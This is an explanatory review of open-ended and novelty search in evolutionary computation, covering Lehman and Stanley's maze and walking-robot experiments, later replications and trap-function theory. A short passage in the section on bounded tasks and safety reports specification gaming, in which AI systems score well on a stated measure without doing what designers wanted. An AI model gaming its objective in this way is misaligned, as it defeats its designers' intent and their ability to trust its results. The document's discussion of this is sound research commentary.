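# Open-ended search without objectives, and whether ambitious discoveries can be reached by aiming at them

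## What open-ended search is and what it claims about goals

Open-ended search has no final goal and keeps producing new and meaningful things. The standard example is biological evolution, which started from something like a single cell and produced photosynthesis, flight and the human brain, though none of them was a target. Researchers in artificial life and evolutionary computation, two neighbouring fields of computer science, have tried for decades to write programs with the same property. Two of them, Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, argue from this work that a stated goal often misleads the search for it, and that major discoveries come through intermediate finds that no fixed goal would have rewarded. Their argument began with work on simulated robots and a website for breeding pictures, and they have since extended it to science, invention, education and artificial intelligence (AI).

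### Search, scores and stepping stones

The argument depends on viewing discovery as search. A search has a space of candidates, a way to vary them, and a rule for choosing which ones to keep. Stanley and Lehman (2015), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, use the set of all possible images as their example. Nearly all look like television static. Some show recognisable things, and a tiny fraction are masterpieces, including ones that nobody has painted yet. On this view, painting a masterpiece means finding it in the set. An evolutionary algorithm searches mechanically. It takes a population of candidates, such as small programs that steer a robot, copies them with random changes, and selects which copies to keep for the next round.

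Selection normally uses an objective function, which scores how close a candidate is to the goal. Researchers in evolutionary computation usually call it a fitness function. For a robot in a maze, the score might depend on the remaining distance to the exit. Stanley and Lehman compare this kind of search to the children's game in which a player hunts for a hidden object while the others call out "hotter" or "colder".

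*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), the main technical paper behind the argument, uses an everyday example to show how such a score can fail. A Chinese finger trap is a woven tube that grips a finger at each end and tightens when the wearer pulls. Suppose the score is the distance between the fingers. Pulling raises the score a little, until the tube is tight and pulling harder doesn't help. This is a local optimum, a position that no small change improves even though better positions exist elsewhere. To get free, the wearer must push the fingers together, which lowers the score. The pushed-together position is a stepping stone, an intermediate find that makes a later discovery reachable, whether or not the two look alike. Deception is the term for this fault in a score, where following the objective function leads away from the goal.

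Someone who knows how the finger trap works gets out in a second, and wants to get out the whole time. People stay stuck when they judge each move by how free it leaves their fingers. A goal is different from a score for closeness to that goal, and people often confuse the two when they argue about this subject.

Lehman and Stanley's working definition of a deceptive problem is looser than the finger trap suggests. They count a problem as deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm, following the objective function, will not solve it in a reasonable time. They acknowledge that this departs from Goldberg's original 1987 definition, which concerned how small blocks of genes combine. Under the looser definition, it is nearly true by definition that following the score fails on deceptive problems. The substantive question is how common such problems are, and specialists disagreed about that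 long before Stanley and Lehman took it up. Some thought deception was overrated as a source of difficulty, while Whitley concluded in 1991 that only problems with some deception in them are challenging at all.

Researchers who train simulated robots to walk have often written a better score by setting a series of graded tasks, each building on the one before. But whoever writes the series must already know the stepping stones, and Lehman and Stanley point out that this may be impossible for an ambitious goal. Other remedies keep the population varied or tolerate some steps that lower the score. These help in some cases, but the same score still guides the search, so they also fail if it is uninformative enough.

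### From artificial worlds to a book about goals

The idea has its roots in artificial life. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) describes how researchers in that field built simulated worlds of digital creatures, hoping to see an explosion of complexity. In Thomas Ray's Tierra, self-copying programs competed for resources on a virtual computer. Larry Yaeger's Polyworld gave its creatures bodies and a flat landscape. Neither had any goal beyond survival and reproduction. Parasites appeared in Tierra, and flocking and foraging in Polyworld, but then new things appeared less often. In 1992 Mark Bedau introduced "activity statistics", which measure how open-ended such a world is, and Alastair Channon's world Geb later passed the most demanding test based on them. Stanley and colleagues were still not satisfied, because these systems visibly fell far short of nature.

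In 2007 Stanley and his students launched a website called Picbreeder. A visitor picks an image from an array, the program mutates it into a new array, and the visitor picks again. Other visitors can later branch off from any published image. *What’s a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), a profile of Stanley's present team published by his employer, Lila Sciences, reports that he once clicked on something like an alien face and found, several generations later, that it had become a racing car. He has treated the surprise as a turning point ever since. Visitors bred many recognisable pictures, mostly without aiming for them.

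Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, turned the idea into an algorithm. Novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm that throws out the objective function and rewards candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones. The designer first supplies a behaviour function, a rule for describing what a candidate does; for a robot in a maze, it can be as simple as the place where the robot ends up. The program also keeps an archive of earlier finds that were novel when they appeared. It scores a new candidate *x* by its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population:

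ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are those nearest neighbours, and dist is a measure of difference that the designer chooses to suit the problem. A high ρ means that few candidates have behaved like this one, so the program breeds from it. If ρ passes a threshold, the candidate also enters the archive. A robot that hits a new wall scores well, whether or not that wall is nearer the exit. Once the program has used up the ways of hitting walls, only a robot that avoids them can score well. The designer cannot tell in advance which finds will lead to something useful, so the program keeps whatever is different, in the hope that novelty will serve as "a proxy for stepping stones".

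Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, argue that novelty is not just another objective. In their field, an objective describes a region of the search space where the designer wants the search to go. Novelty is not tied to any region. It depends on what the search has already visited, so a behaviour that earns a reward today earns less once others like it exist. They concede that the argument is partly about words, but there is a real difference between rewarding novelty and rewarding progress towards a chosen region.

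The full 2011 paper added a simulated walking robot to the mazes, and in both settings novelty search beat the same algorithm with an objective function. Stanley and Lehman extended the argument beyond algorithms in their 2015 book. They observe that computers needed vacuum tubes, but nobody developed vacuum tubes in order to compute. If the stepping stones to great things rarely resemble those things, they argue, then people who measure progress by resemblance will discard the stepping stones, in a laboratory or a school as much as in a maze. They propose collecting stepping stones instead, by following whatever seems novel or interesting, keeping many paths open, and letting people with different tastes build on one another's finds. They distinguish this from aimless wandering.

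The idea has since become more central to AI research. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) cites an argument by Hughes and colleagues that open-endedness is essential for artificial superintelligence. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* repeated the picture-breeding with AI agents instead of people. Stanley and Lehman now work at Lila Sciences, where they apply open-ended search to materials, chemistry and medicine.

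### How strong the claim is

People who discuss this work are often discussing different claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The weak claim is that some objectives mislead some searches, which a single clear case is enough to establish. Lehman and Stanley assert it without qualification in 2008 and 2011, and they conclude in the 2011 abstract that "some problems are best solved by methods that ignore the objective". But they also say that novelty search is "not a panacea" and warn readers not to conclude that it is "better" than search by objective. They expect it to struggle where the space of possible behaviours is too vast. They also note that it has no tendency to refine a solution once it has found one, and they suggest returning to an objective function for that.

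The middle claim is that the more ambitious a goal is, the less useful measured progress toward it is as a guide for the search. Lehman and Stanley called this a "rule of thumb" in 2008 and made it the central hypothesis of their 2011 chapter, writing that "Most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves." They tested it there on 360 random mazes. Novelty search coped better than objective-based search as the mazes grew harder, but it seldom solved the hardest ones reliably. Much of the book also rests on this claim, though Stanley and Lehman grant that objectives "work perfectly well for more modest pursuits", such as raising a factory's efficiency by five per cent.

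The middle claim is weakest in its use of the word "ambitious". In the mazes, the word refers to the length of the shortest path to the exit. In the book, it describes goals "whose achievement is anything but certain", which makes it close to a truism that ambitious goals are hard to reach. The more interesting claim is that the score becomes less informative as goals become more ambitious. Testing that requires a measure of ambition that does not already depend on failure. Path length works for a maze, but it is much less clear how to measure the ambition of a goal like curing cancer.

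The strong claim is that great discoveries come only when nobody is seeking them. Lehman and Stanley approach it at the end of the 2011 chapter, where they suggest that perhaps nobody can deliberately drive a search to our most ambitious objectives. Their book goes further. In the boldest passage, quoted in FoAM's reading notes, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman conclude that, if their paradox is true, the best way to achieve greatness "is to have no objective at all". Just before that, however, they write that the greatest achievements "become less likely" when people make them objectives, which is a weaker claim because unlikely things still happen. They also propose that almost nobody developed a prerequisite of a major invention with that invention in mind. This may well be right, but it leaves open whether people can take the last step by aiming at the invention.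 The Wright brothers, for example, were trying to fly when they used a kind of engine that others had invented for other purposes.

Their wording elsewhere is milder. In the abstract of *Questioning Objectives*, the book's opening chapter, Stanley and Lehman (2015) claim only that "in many cases objectives actually restrain us". The Night Science podcast episode *Why greatness cannot be planned with Kenneth Stanley* summarises his view as being that ambitious objectives "often backfire". Readers tend to remember the stronger version. *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* summarises the book as holding that ambitious objectives are "not only useless but actively detrimental". One great discovery that somebody sought and found is enough to refute the "only" in the strong claim. The "less likely" version is harder to settle, because it requires counting failures as well as successes,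 both among people who aimed and among people who did not.

### What a goal is for

The role a goal plays in a search also matters. A guiding objective determines which candidates to keep and build on at every step. A stopping test only checks whether the search has reached the goal. Before a search begins, someone's goal usually determines which problem to work on.

Novelty search removes the objective only as a guide to the search. Lehman and Stanley note that they must still check each candidate against the goal to know when to stop. They also chose the maze and the robot, and they described behaviour by where the robot ends up, a natural choice for someone who wants it to reach a particular place. So when novelty search "solves" a maze, a person with a goal has framed the problem and written the test for a solution. The experiments provide evidence about whether an objective should guide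 a search, but little about whether research can do without a problem or a test.

Picbreeder comes closer to having no goal at all. An individual visitor may well have wanted a butterfly, but the site as a whole had no target picture and no point at which it was finished. The book relies on this difference, since many people with conflicting aims can together carry out a search with no single aim. Read this way, the argument opposes imposing one goal on all scientists, but not individual scientists having goals of their own.

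*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) says that current AI discovery systems set their own subgoals within a task, but calls for agents that eventually formulate the problems themselves and even propose their own fitness function or benchmark. Of the systems it reviews, AutoDiscovery comes closest. It chooses its own questions without a stated research goal, but only within datasets that people have supplied.

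### Bounded tasks and safety

One practical question is whether people can advance a field by dividing it into bounded tasks, each with a limited scope, criteria for success and a clear end point. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, gives a reason for doubt. In science, goals change as evidence comes in, and reframing a question often matters as much as answering it, yet most current methods assume a fixed objective. A research programme made of bounded tasks also closely resembles the graded series of tasks that robot trainers write, and its designer would likewise need to know the stepping stones in advance. However, success criteria can be used only to decide when a task is finished, without steering the work before then. David D'Ambrosio, a principal scientist on Stanley's own team, also sees some value in targets. He told Lila Sciences that "having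 a grounded goal helps you focus the research".

The other question is whether search without a goal is safe. Search with a goal has a well-known problem called specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the stated measure without doing what its designer wanted. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), including Lehman, collect 26 anecdotes of surprising AI behaviour, many of them of this kind. The remedy they favour includes well-scoped objectives, rigorous verification and human judgement. Removing the guiding objective removes the score that a system could game in this way. It also removes the only part of the search that specifies what the designer wants it to produce, and a novelty score ranks a dangerous find as high as a harmless one if both are equally new.

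## Maze and walking-robot experiments

The experimental case against guiding objectives began with Lehman and Stanley's comparison of two versions of an existing evolutionary algorithm. One version used an objective function and the other used a novelty score, with everything else the same, and they counted how often each reached the goal. Most of the evidence, both theirs and others', comes from mazes, because mazes take little computation to simulate and their dead ends are easy to see.

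### The novelty score in a worked example

Each candidate in the maze experiments is a small neural network that steers a simulated robot for a fixed time. Novelty search records where the robot stops and scores the network by ρ, the average distance from that point to the *k* nearest stopping points in the population and the archive. It then breeds new networks from the highest scorers.

In an invented example with k = 2, the exit is at (30, 40), and four earlier robots stopped at (33, 34), (30, 30), (12, 5) and (6, 8). Robot X stops at (30, 34), in a dead end six units from the exit. Its nearest neighbours are (33, 34), at a distance of 3, and (30, 30), at a distance of 4, so its score is (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5. Robot Y stops at (0, 0), 50 units from the exit. Its nearest neighbours are (6, 8), at a distance of 10, and (12, 5), at a distance of 13, so its score is (10 + 13)/2 = 11.5. Novelty search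 therefore favours Y, whereas an objective function that measures distance to the exit would favour X.

With a threshold of 6, Y also enters the archive and X does not. If a third robot then stops at (0, 0), the same point as Y, its nearest neighbours are Y, at a distance of 0, and (6, 8), at a distance of 10. It scores 5, the mean of those distances, whereas Y scored 11.5 for the same behaviour.

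In their own mazes, Lehman and Stanley used 15 neighbours, squared the distances, and started with a threshold of 6. According to *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011), the threshold then rises by a fixed fraction when too many candidates enter the archive over a given period, and falls when too few do.

### The two original mazes

The robot in Lehman and Stanley's mazes had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest wall and four that registered the direction of the exit. Its neural network turned these readings into one command for turning and one for moving. Lehman and Stanley evolved the networks with an algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which starts with very small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. NEAT also makes similar networks compete mainly with one another, which gives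 a new design time to improve before older ones displace it.

The experiment had three conditions with identical NEAT settings. In the fitness condition, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the exit, measured in a straight line. In the novelty condition, it scored higher the farther it finished from where other robots had finished. In the third condition, scores were random. Fitness and novelty both used only the robot's final position, so neither score used richer information. Each condition had 40 runs per maze, and each run allowed up to 250,000 evaluations, each of which was one robot's attempt at the maze. A robot that finished within five units of the exit counted as a solution.

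The medium maze has dead ends alongside a winding route. Fitness-based search and novelty search both solved it in every run, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and fitness-based search needed 56,334. Random selection solved it in 21 of 40 runs. The hard maze has a dead end close to the exit, and a robot must explore places that score much worse before it can reach the exit. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, with an average of 35,109 evaluations when it succeeded. Fitness-based search solved it in 3 runs and random selection in 4.

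On the hard maze, selecting robots for closeness to the exit worked no better than selecting them at random. The score therefore gave the search no useful guidance, which is a stronger result than a difference in speed. A lack of variety among the networks cannot explain the failure, since NEAT already has a mechanism to preserve variety. Robots in the novelty condition could still sense the direction of the exit, but the exit played no part in selection.

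Results varied widely around the averages. On the medium maze, the standard deviation for novelty search was 20,447 evaluations, which is more than the mean. More importantly, Lehman and Stanley drew both mazes themselves, with dead ends that lead towards the exit. Mazes like these can show how badly a score may fail, but not how often scores fail.

Further tests on the hard maze checked how much the result depended on details. Capping the archive at 250 entries did no harm, and all 40 runs succeeded. Recording the robot's position 200 times along its route, which produced a behaviour description of 400 numbers, also made little difference. Making the description less precise had surprisingly little effect too. When the maze was divided into a grid and robots in the same square counted as identical, only the coarsest grids slowed the search noticeably. The slowest search used a grid of 16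 squares and needed 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times the original figure.

### Open mazes and bad descriptions

Two other changes did make novelty search ineffective. In the first, Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, so a robot could wander into the empty space around it. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs and fitness-based search in 2, not a significant difference.

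Outside the maze, a robot can always stop somewhere new by drifting off at a slightly different angle, without learning anything about avoiding walls. Inside a closed maze, the easy places soon run out, and only a robot that steers well can reach a new one. The outer walls therefore helped direct the search toward robots that steer well, as an objective normally would. *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, by Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, uses a similar set of mazes and reports that a robot can reach the exit of its hard maze without crossing about 30% of the space. In its open maze, 99.5% of the reachable space is irrelevant.

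The fitness condition also failed in the open maze, so the result doesn't justify going back to the objective. But it does limit what we can conclude from the 39 successes in 40 runs, because most ambitious problems look more like the open maze, with endless ways to be different that lead nowhere useful. Lehman and Stanley suggested a minimal criterion, which candidates must meet before their novelty counts, as one way to cope with such spaces.

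The second change was to the behaviour function, which now recorded only the robot's fitness, meaning its distance from the exit, instead of where it stopped. All positions equally far from the exit then counted as the same behaviour. A robot that had found the real route might therefore not count as novel if another had got stuck in a dead end at the same distance. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs with this description, down from 39 when only the description was different. Ordinary fitness selection succeeded in 3, so even a search for unusual scores did better than a search for high ones. Someone who gives up the objective still has to decide which differences between candidates count, and a poor decision can remove most of the benefit.

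### The walking robot

To test whether novelty search had succeeded only because mazes suited it, Lehman and Stanley tried it on a problem that many robotics researchers had worked on, teaching a simulated pair of legs to walk. The robot had hips and backward-bending knees, with six joint movements to control. Its network received only two signals, which indicated whether each foot was touching the ground. An attempt ended after 15 simulated seconds or when the robot fell.

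The fitness score was the square of the distance travelled, which is a poor guide early in the search. Almost all robots controlled by random networks fall over at once, and one that lunges forward as it falls scores higher than one that tries a clumsy rhythmic step and topples on the spot. Selecting by this score therefore discards the early signs of rhythm that walking needs.

Novelty search's behaviour function recorded the position of the robot's centre of mass once a second. Over 50 runs per condition, the best robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres with fitness, a statistically significant difference. The longest walk was 13.7 metres for novelty search and 6.8 for fitness. Only three of the 50 fitness runs produced a robot that walked more than four metres. About 80% of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the fitness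 runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps.

Novelty search also outperformed fitness-based search in the walking experiment, but by less than in the hard maze, and the comparison is less clean. The novelty score used the robot's position at every second, whereas the fitness score used only the start and the end. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge this and argue that a fitness function could not use the extra positions without favouring one style of walking. Their argument is reasonable, but the two conditions still differed in the information they used as well as in what they rewarded. Novelty and the goal also overlap more here than in a maze. A robot that walks farther than any before it ends up somewhere new, so novelty search rewards it too.

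The fitness condition was also handicapped by design. Researchers who evolve walking robots usually build in some help, such as graded tasks, forced symmetry between the legs or a supplied rhythm. Lehman and Stanley left all of this out to keep the problem as hard and as general as possible. Novelty search therefore beat a plain distance score, but the experiment didn't test it against the best setup a robotics engineer could devise. A mean speed of about 27 centimetres a second also leaves plenty of room for improvement.

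### Repetitions and harder mazes

Other researchers soon repeated the maze experiment. Lehman and Stanley report that Mouret did so in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm that had no mechanism like NEAT's for protecting new designs. Selecting for novelty alone found solutions fastest, and selecting for both novelty and fitness found more exact ones.

In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis kept NEAT and its original settings, ran each method 100 times per maze, and added two harder mazes. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), Herel, Zogatova and colleagues did not use NEAT. They gave each robot a simple network of fixed size and mutated it by adding random noise to its connection strengths. They rebuilt the two original mazes and joined them to make a third, "super-hard" maze.

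| Experiment | Maze | Runs per method | Successes with fitness | Successes with novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and Stanley | Hard | 40 | 3 | 39 |
| Herel and colleagues | Medium | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Herel and colleagues | Hard | 50 | 0 | 23 |
| Herel and colleagues | Super-hard | 50 | 0 | 14 |
| Gravina and colleagues | Very hard | 100 | 0 | 85 |
| Gravina and colleagues | Extremely hard | 100 | 0 | 48 |

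When the two methods perform differently in these mazes, novelty search always does better, usually by a lot. Its reliability depends on the rest of the algorithm. On the hard maze, it succeeded in 93 of 100 runs for Gravina and colleagues, who used NEAT, but in fewer than half of the runs for Herel and colleagues, who did not. Their settings differed in other ways too, so NEAT may not fully explain the gap.

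Novelty search also gets worse as mazes get harder. In the experiments of Gravina and colleagues, its success rate fell from 93% in the hard maze to 85% in the very hard one and 48% in the extremely hard one. The shortest routes to the exit in these mazes are 360, 442 and 552 units long. The success rate fell even though the robots had more time to move and the search had more generations in the two harder mazes. These results are consistent with the claim that a distance score is less useful for more ambitious goals, but novelty search declines too, although it does so in harder mazes than a distance score does.

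Both groups were promoting their own methods and used novelty search as the baseline. Surprise search, from Gravina and colleagues, predicts where the next robots will finish by extending the trend of the last two generations, and rewards robots that finish elsewhere. It solved the two harder mazes 99 and 67 times out of 100. Sugar Search, from Herel and colleagues, scatters tokens around the maze and rewards a robot for each one it reaches first. It solved the hard and super-hard mazes 35 and 24 times out of 50. Neither method uses distance to the exit to guide the search. Their results strengthen the case against scoring robots by that distance, but also weaken any suggestion that novelty is special as a replacement.

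All these mazes were designed to be deceptive. The best evidence on how often deception occurs comes from another part of the same study, in which Gravina and colleagues had a program generate 60 mazes by placing walls with random gaps. They chose the range of wall numbers to avoid trivial or impossible mazes, but they did not arrange the dead ends. Each method had 50 runs per maze. Novelty search succeeded more often than fitness-based search in 40% of the mazes and less often in 15%, and the two tied in the other 45%. Novelty search took an average of 76,225 evaluations per success, about a tenth fewer than the 84,398 for fitness-based search.

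This advantage is much smaller than the famous hard maze suggests. Novelty search also tended to fail in the mazes where fitness-based search failed most often. Novelty search is the better choice for an unfamiliar maze of this kind, but the choice will often make no difference, and fitness-based search will sometimes do better.

### Tasks where novelty alone fell short

Results outside mazes are more mixed. In 2011, Cuccu and Gomez tried novelty search on a deceptive task in which a robot has to push a box and far more distinct behaviours are possible than in a maze. Selecting for novelty alone did no better than selecting for fitness. A weighted sum of the novelty and fitness scores did better than either one, as Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013) recount in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*.

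Gomes and colleagues compared novelty search with fitness-based search on swarms, groups of simulated robots that all have the same network. In one task, seven robots had to gather in a single cluster, and the fitness score rewarded them for finishing close to their common centre. The score was not deceptive, since fitness-based search found good solutions in nearly all of its 30 runs. Novelty search's best results were about equal when its behaviour function recorded the robots' average distance from their centre and the number of clusters throughout the run. They were significantly worse when the function recorded only the number of clusters.

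Even here, novelty search found a strategy that fitness-based search missed. In some of its solutions, the robots first went to the walls of the arena and followed them until they met. Cockroaches also gather by following walls. Fitness selection tended to discard these robots early because heading for the walls spreads the robots out, which lowers the fitness score.

The other task was deceptive. Five robots had to share a charging station that could hold only one of them, and the score depended mainly on how many were still running at the end. Fitness-based search got close to the maximum score in 10 of 30 runs, but in another 10 it never found a solution in which even one robot consistently survived. Novelty search did well reliably when the behaviour function recorded the number of survivors and their average energy. When Gomes and colleagues added the robots' average speed and average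 distance from the station, results became significantly worse, because the search could keep finding new behaviours in robots that moved at different speeds and all ran out of power.

Two methods that combined novelty and fitness recovered most of the lost performance. One used a weighted sum that counted novelty three times as much as fitness. The other ignored the novelty of any candidate whose fitness fell below a gradually rising threshold. Both did significantly better than novelty alone with the longer description, but all three did about equally well with the short one.

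The short description consists of the same two quantities as the fitness function. In a space with only those two dimensions, a swarm in which every robot survives with plenty of energy sits in a far corner, and a search that spreads out in all directions will eventually get there. The search no longer used the objective to rank candidates, but the designers had used it to decide what to measure. A good part of novelty search's success in the charging task therefore came from knowledge of the goal. This approach does not always work, since describing robots by their fitness alone hurt novelty search in the hard maze.

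### Was the objective badly chosen?

One objection to all these experiments is that fitness-based search lost because its fitness function was poor. As Gravina and colleagues note, the straight-line distance to the exit ignores the walls. A better score would measure the shortest open route from the robot's final position to the exit. A robot in the dead end beside the exit would then score badly because its route to the exit is long. Every step along that route would improve the score, so no spot in the maze would trap the search. On this view, the hard maze shows only that search can be misled by a bad score, which was not in dispute.

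Lehman and Stanley concede that the straight-line score would guide a search well in a maze without deceptive obstacles, but argue that the score looked reasonable to begin with. People have no obvious way to tell that a score is deceptive until they see a search fail.

The main reply to the complaint is that nobody can write the better score without already knowing the route, which is also true of graded tasks. Kistemaker and Whiteson add that writing a behaviour function also takes knowledge, but less. The designer must know which features of behaviour matter, but not how they matter.

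For the mazes, this reply is weaker than it sounds. The experimenters had the map, so a standard program could have quickly worked out the shortest route from every point. That would not have given away the solution, because the task was to evolve a network that can drive the route. Lehman and Stanley themselves stress that the task is not pathfinding. Anyone who only wanted a robot to get through the hard maze would do well to try the path-length score first. The maze therefore supports the broader argument only as a model of problems for which there is no map. The reply is a good one for those problems, because a person who could say how many steps remained to an unknown discovery, and in which direction, would already have solved most of the problem.

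The complaint is strongest when designers have partial knowledge of the problem. For example, engineers can make the score for a walking robot less misleading by building in a rhythm, even if they haven't solved walking. But partial fixes can backfire. In the charging task, Gomes and colleagues expected that almost no robots would survive at first, which would leave the search unable to tell one candidate from another, so they added a small reward for average energy. The reward guided the search, but in some runs it led to swarms that saved energy by hardly moving, never found the charging station and died.

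Neither Lehman and Stanley nor Gravina and colleagues tested a path-length score. It might not win as easily as one would expect from the map, because evolution changes a robot's network rather than its position, and a small change to the network can send the robot somewhere completely different. A fairer test would compare novelty search with several distance scores that account for a quarter of the walls, half of them, and so on up to the full map. This would measure how much someone has to know about a problem before an objective guides the search better than novelty does.

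## What theory says about when ignoring the goal helps

In a maze, it is hard to calculate how much a designer's knowledge helps, because nobody can predict where a robot will go after a change to its neural network. Strings of bits are easier to analyse. A 20-bit problem shows how much a search can gain by ignoring its score, and how strongly that gain depends on the behaviour function.

### A trap with 20 bits

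Each candidate is a string of 20 zeros and ones. Its fitness is the number of zeros it contains, except that the string of 20 ones has the highest fitness. Researchers call this a trap function because nearly every improvement in the score leads away from the best string.

Suppose an evolutionary algorithm starts with a 20-bit string of all zeros. On each try, it copies the string, flips each bit with probability 1/20, and keeps the copy unless it scores lower. A copy with between 1 and 19 ones has fewer zeros than the original, so it scores lower and the algorithm rejects it. The algorithm can reach all ones only by flipping all 20 bits at once, which has a probability of (1/20)²⁰ and so takes 20²⁰ tries on average, or about 10²⁶. At a billion tries a second, that would take more than three billion years. Guessing whole strings at random would take an average of 2²⁰ tries, or 1,048,576,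 so following the score takes about 10²⁰ times as many tries as guessing.

Now suppose that the search uses fitness only to recognise the best string when it appears. Its behaviour function is the number of ones, and its archive keeps one string for each number, so it never holds more than 21. The search always copies the string with the most ones, which is usually also the newest. If that string has *j* ones, it has 20 − *j* zeros. The chance that a copy flips exactly one of those zeros and nothing else is

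(20 − j) × (1/20) × (19/20)¹⁹

The last factor is about 0.377, slightly more than 1/e, where e is about 2.718. The average wait for a string with more ones is therefore at most e × 20/(20 − *j*) tries. Adding the waits from *j* = 0 to *j* = 19 gives

e × 20 × (1/20 + 1/19 + … + 1/2 + 1) = e × 20 × H(20)

The sum in brackets, H(20), is about 3.598, so the search needs at most about 196 tries on average. A copy that gains two ones at once only reduces the number of tries.

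However, always copying the string with the most ones gives the search a direction, and a fair test should leave that out. If the search instead picks a parent at random from the archive, nothing in the method favours ones over zeros. It still picks the string with the most ones at least once in every 21 tries on average, so the limit rises to 21 × 196, or about 4,100 tries. A novelty score would do better than random picking. If the archive holds strings with 0, 1, 2 and 3 ones and the score is the average distance to the two nearest neighbours, the strings at the two ends score 1.5 and those in the middle score 1. The search would mostly copy strings from the ends, including the one with the most ones, where progress happens.

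The search needs fewer tries because of the behaviour function. If the whole string counts as the behaviour, there are about a million behaviours, and any string not yet in the archive counts as new. The archive fills up with strings that have about ten ones, because 184,756 strings have exactly ten and only one has 20. A search that picks parents at random from this archive has little to guide it and would need on the order of a million tries on average, as guessing does. A novelty score based on the number of differing bits might help somewhat, since all ones is as far as possible from all zeros, but most of the advantage would still be lost.

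Weise, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Fitness Assignment*, tested a related idea on traps and other standard problems. Their method counts how often each fitness value occurs and prefers strings with rare values, good or bad. On a trap, a search that stays at all zeros keeps raising the count for that value until the method prefers a string with fewer zeros. The ordinary algorithm's running time on a trap grows exponentially with the length of the string. With the new rule, the average time in their experiments appeared to grow only polynomially, that is, as a fixed power of the length. The rule slowed the search on problems the ordinary algorithms already solved well. It also did not help every algorithm on "plateau" problems, in which many neighbouring strings have the same score.

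### Which candidates should count as the same

Lehman and Stanley attributed novelty search's success partly to many candidates sharing the same behaviour, which leaves less to explore. But a behaviour function that assigned the same behaviour to every 20-bit string would leave even less to explore, and the search would have no basis for choosing between candidates. Kistemaker and Whiteson therefore add the condition that candidates with the same behaviour should have descendants with similar prospects.

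They measure those prospects by descendant fitness probability, the probability that a candidate *x* will have a descendant of fitness *f* after *K* generations of mutation. The first step is to find the probability G of each possible descendant *y*:

G₀(x, y) = 1 if x = y, and 0 otherwise

Gₖ(x, y) = the sum over all z of Gₖ₋₁(x, z) × Pr(z mutates into y)

Here the subscript *k* is the number of generations, up to *K*. Adding the probabilities of all descendants with fitness *f* gives the descendant fitness probability. Two candidates have the same prospects if these probabilities match for every *K* and every *f*. Kistemaker and Whiteson leave mating out of the definition because including it would make a candidate's prospects depend on the rest of the population, which keeps changing.

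In the 20-bit trap, strings with the same number of ones are equally likely to lead to the all-ones string, because every position is equally likely to mutate. A string with 18 ones, however, becomes all ones in a single step about once in 1,000 tries, compared with about once in 3 × 10²³ for a string with two ones. Yet the string with two ones has far higher fitness, because it has 18 zeros rather than two. Counting ones is close to an ideal behaviour function here, because it groups together only strings that are equally promising.

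Describing solutions by their fitness works on the trap because each fitness value belongs to exactly one number of ones. The same kind of description hurt novelty search in the hard maze because robots at the same distance from the exit can have very different chances of reaching it.

Kistemaker and Whiteson turned the idea into two hypotheses. The first is that merging candidates with identical prospects should save time if the behaviour function treats them as different, because the search would otherwise explore the same possibilities twice. The second is that merging candidates with different prospects can help only if their prospects are at least similar and their behaviours were far apart before the merger. If the behaviours were already close, novelty search gave little reward for telling them apart, so merging them saves little time.

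Kistemaker and Whiteson first tested the hypotheses on a square grid of 10,000 cells, where a search had to move a point from one corner to the opposite corner. Each setting had 70 runs with a limit of two million evaluations. When they added three irrelevant points to the candidate and included them in the behaviour, 29 of the 70 runs failed. With only the relevant point, the average was 63,440 evaluations. The grid is symmetrical about the diagonal from start to goal, so they treated each cell as identical to its mirror image. This merged cells with the same prospects of reaching the goal and cut the average to 27,427. Folding the grid along the other diagonal produced a behaviour space of the same size, but only 6 of 70 runs succeeded. That fold lays the goal on top of the start, so reaching the goal would not have counted as new behaviour.

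To test the second hypothesis, they merged neighbouring cells into larger squares. This never helped, and it did harm once the squares were wider than a typical mutation could cross, because the search then had to wander at random inside each square. With mutations of up to three cells in each direction, squares two cells wide made no significant difference, but squares five cells wide slowed the search. In another test, on a smaller grid with a wall, merging distant cells with similar prospects cut the number of evaluations by more than half. Merging cells that the wall separated slowed the search slightly, but not significantly.

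These grids let Kistemaker and Whiteson calculate the prospects exactly, which is impossible in a real problem. In mazes they had to assume that robots stopping in the same place had similar prospects. They compared describing a robot by its final position with describing it by eight positions along its route. In the medium maze the shorter description worked better, as the second hypothesis predicts. In the hard maze it made no difference, but the eight positions there were closely correlated, so the longer description added few real distinctions. In a new star-shaped maze with narrow corridors, the shorter description did much worse, contrary to their prediction. They suspect that robots stuck at the same place in a corridor had reached it in different ways and had different prospects. If so, the result fits the theory, but final position, the obvious behaviour function, was the wrong one,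 and nobody would have known that before running the search.

### Where novelty search goes in the long run

A behaviour becomes less novel as others like it appear, so novelty search tends to fill gaps in the behaviour space. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) concluded in *Novelty search* that the method eventually behaves like uniform random sampling of that space. They proposed this as a model and checked that it fits a classic novelty search experiment.

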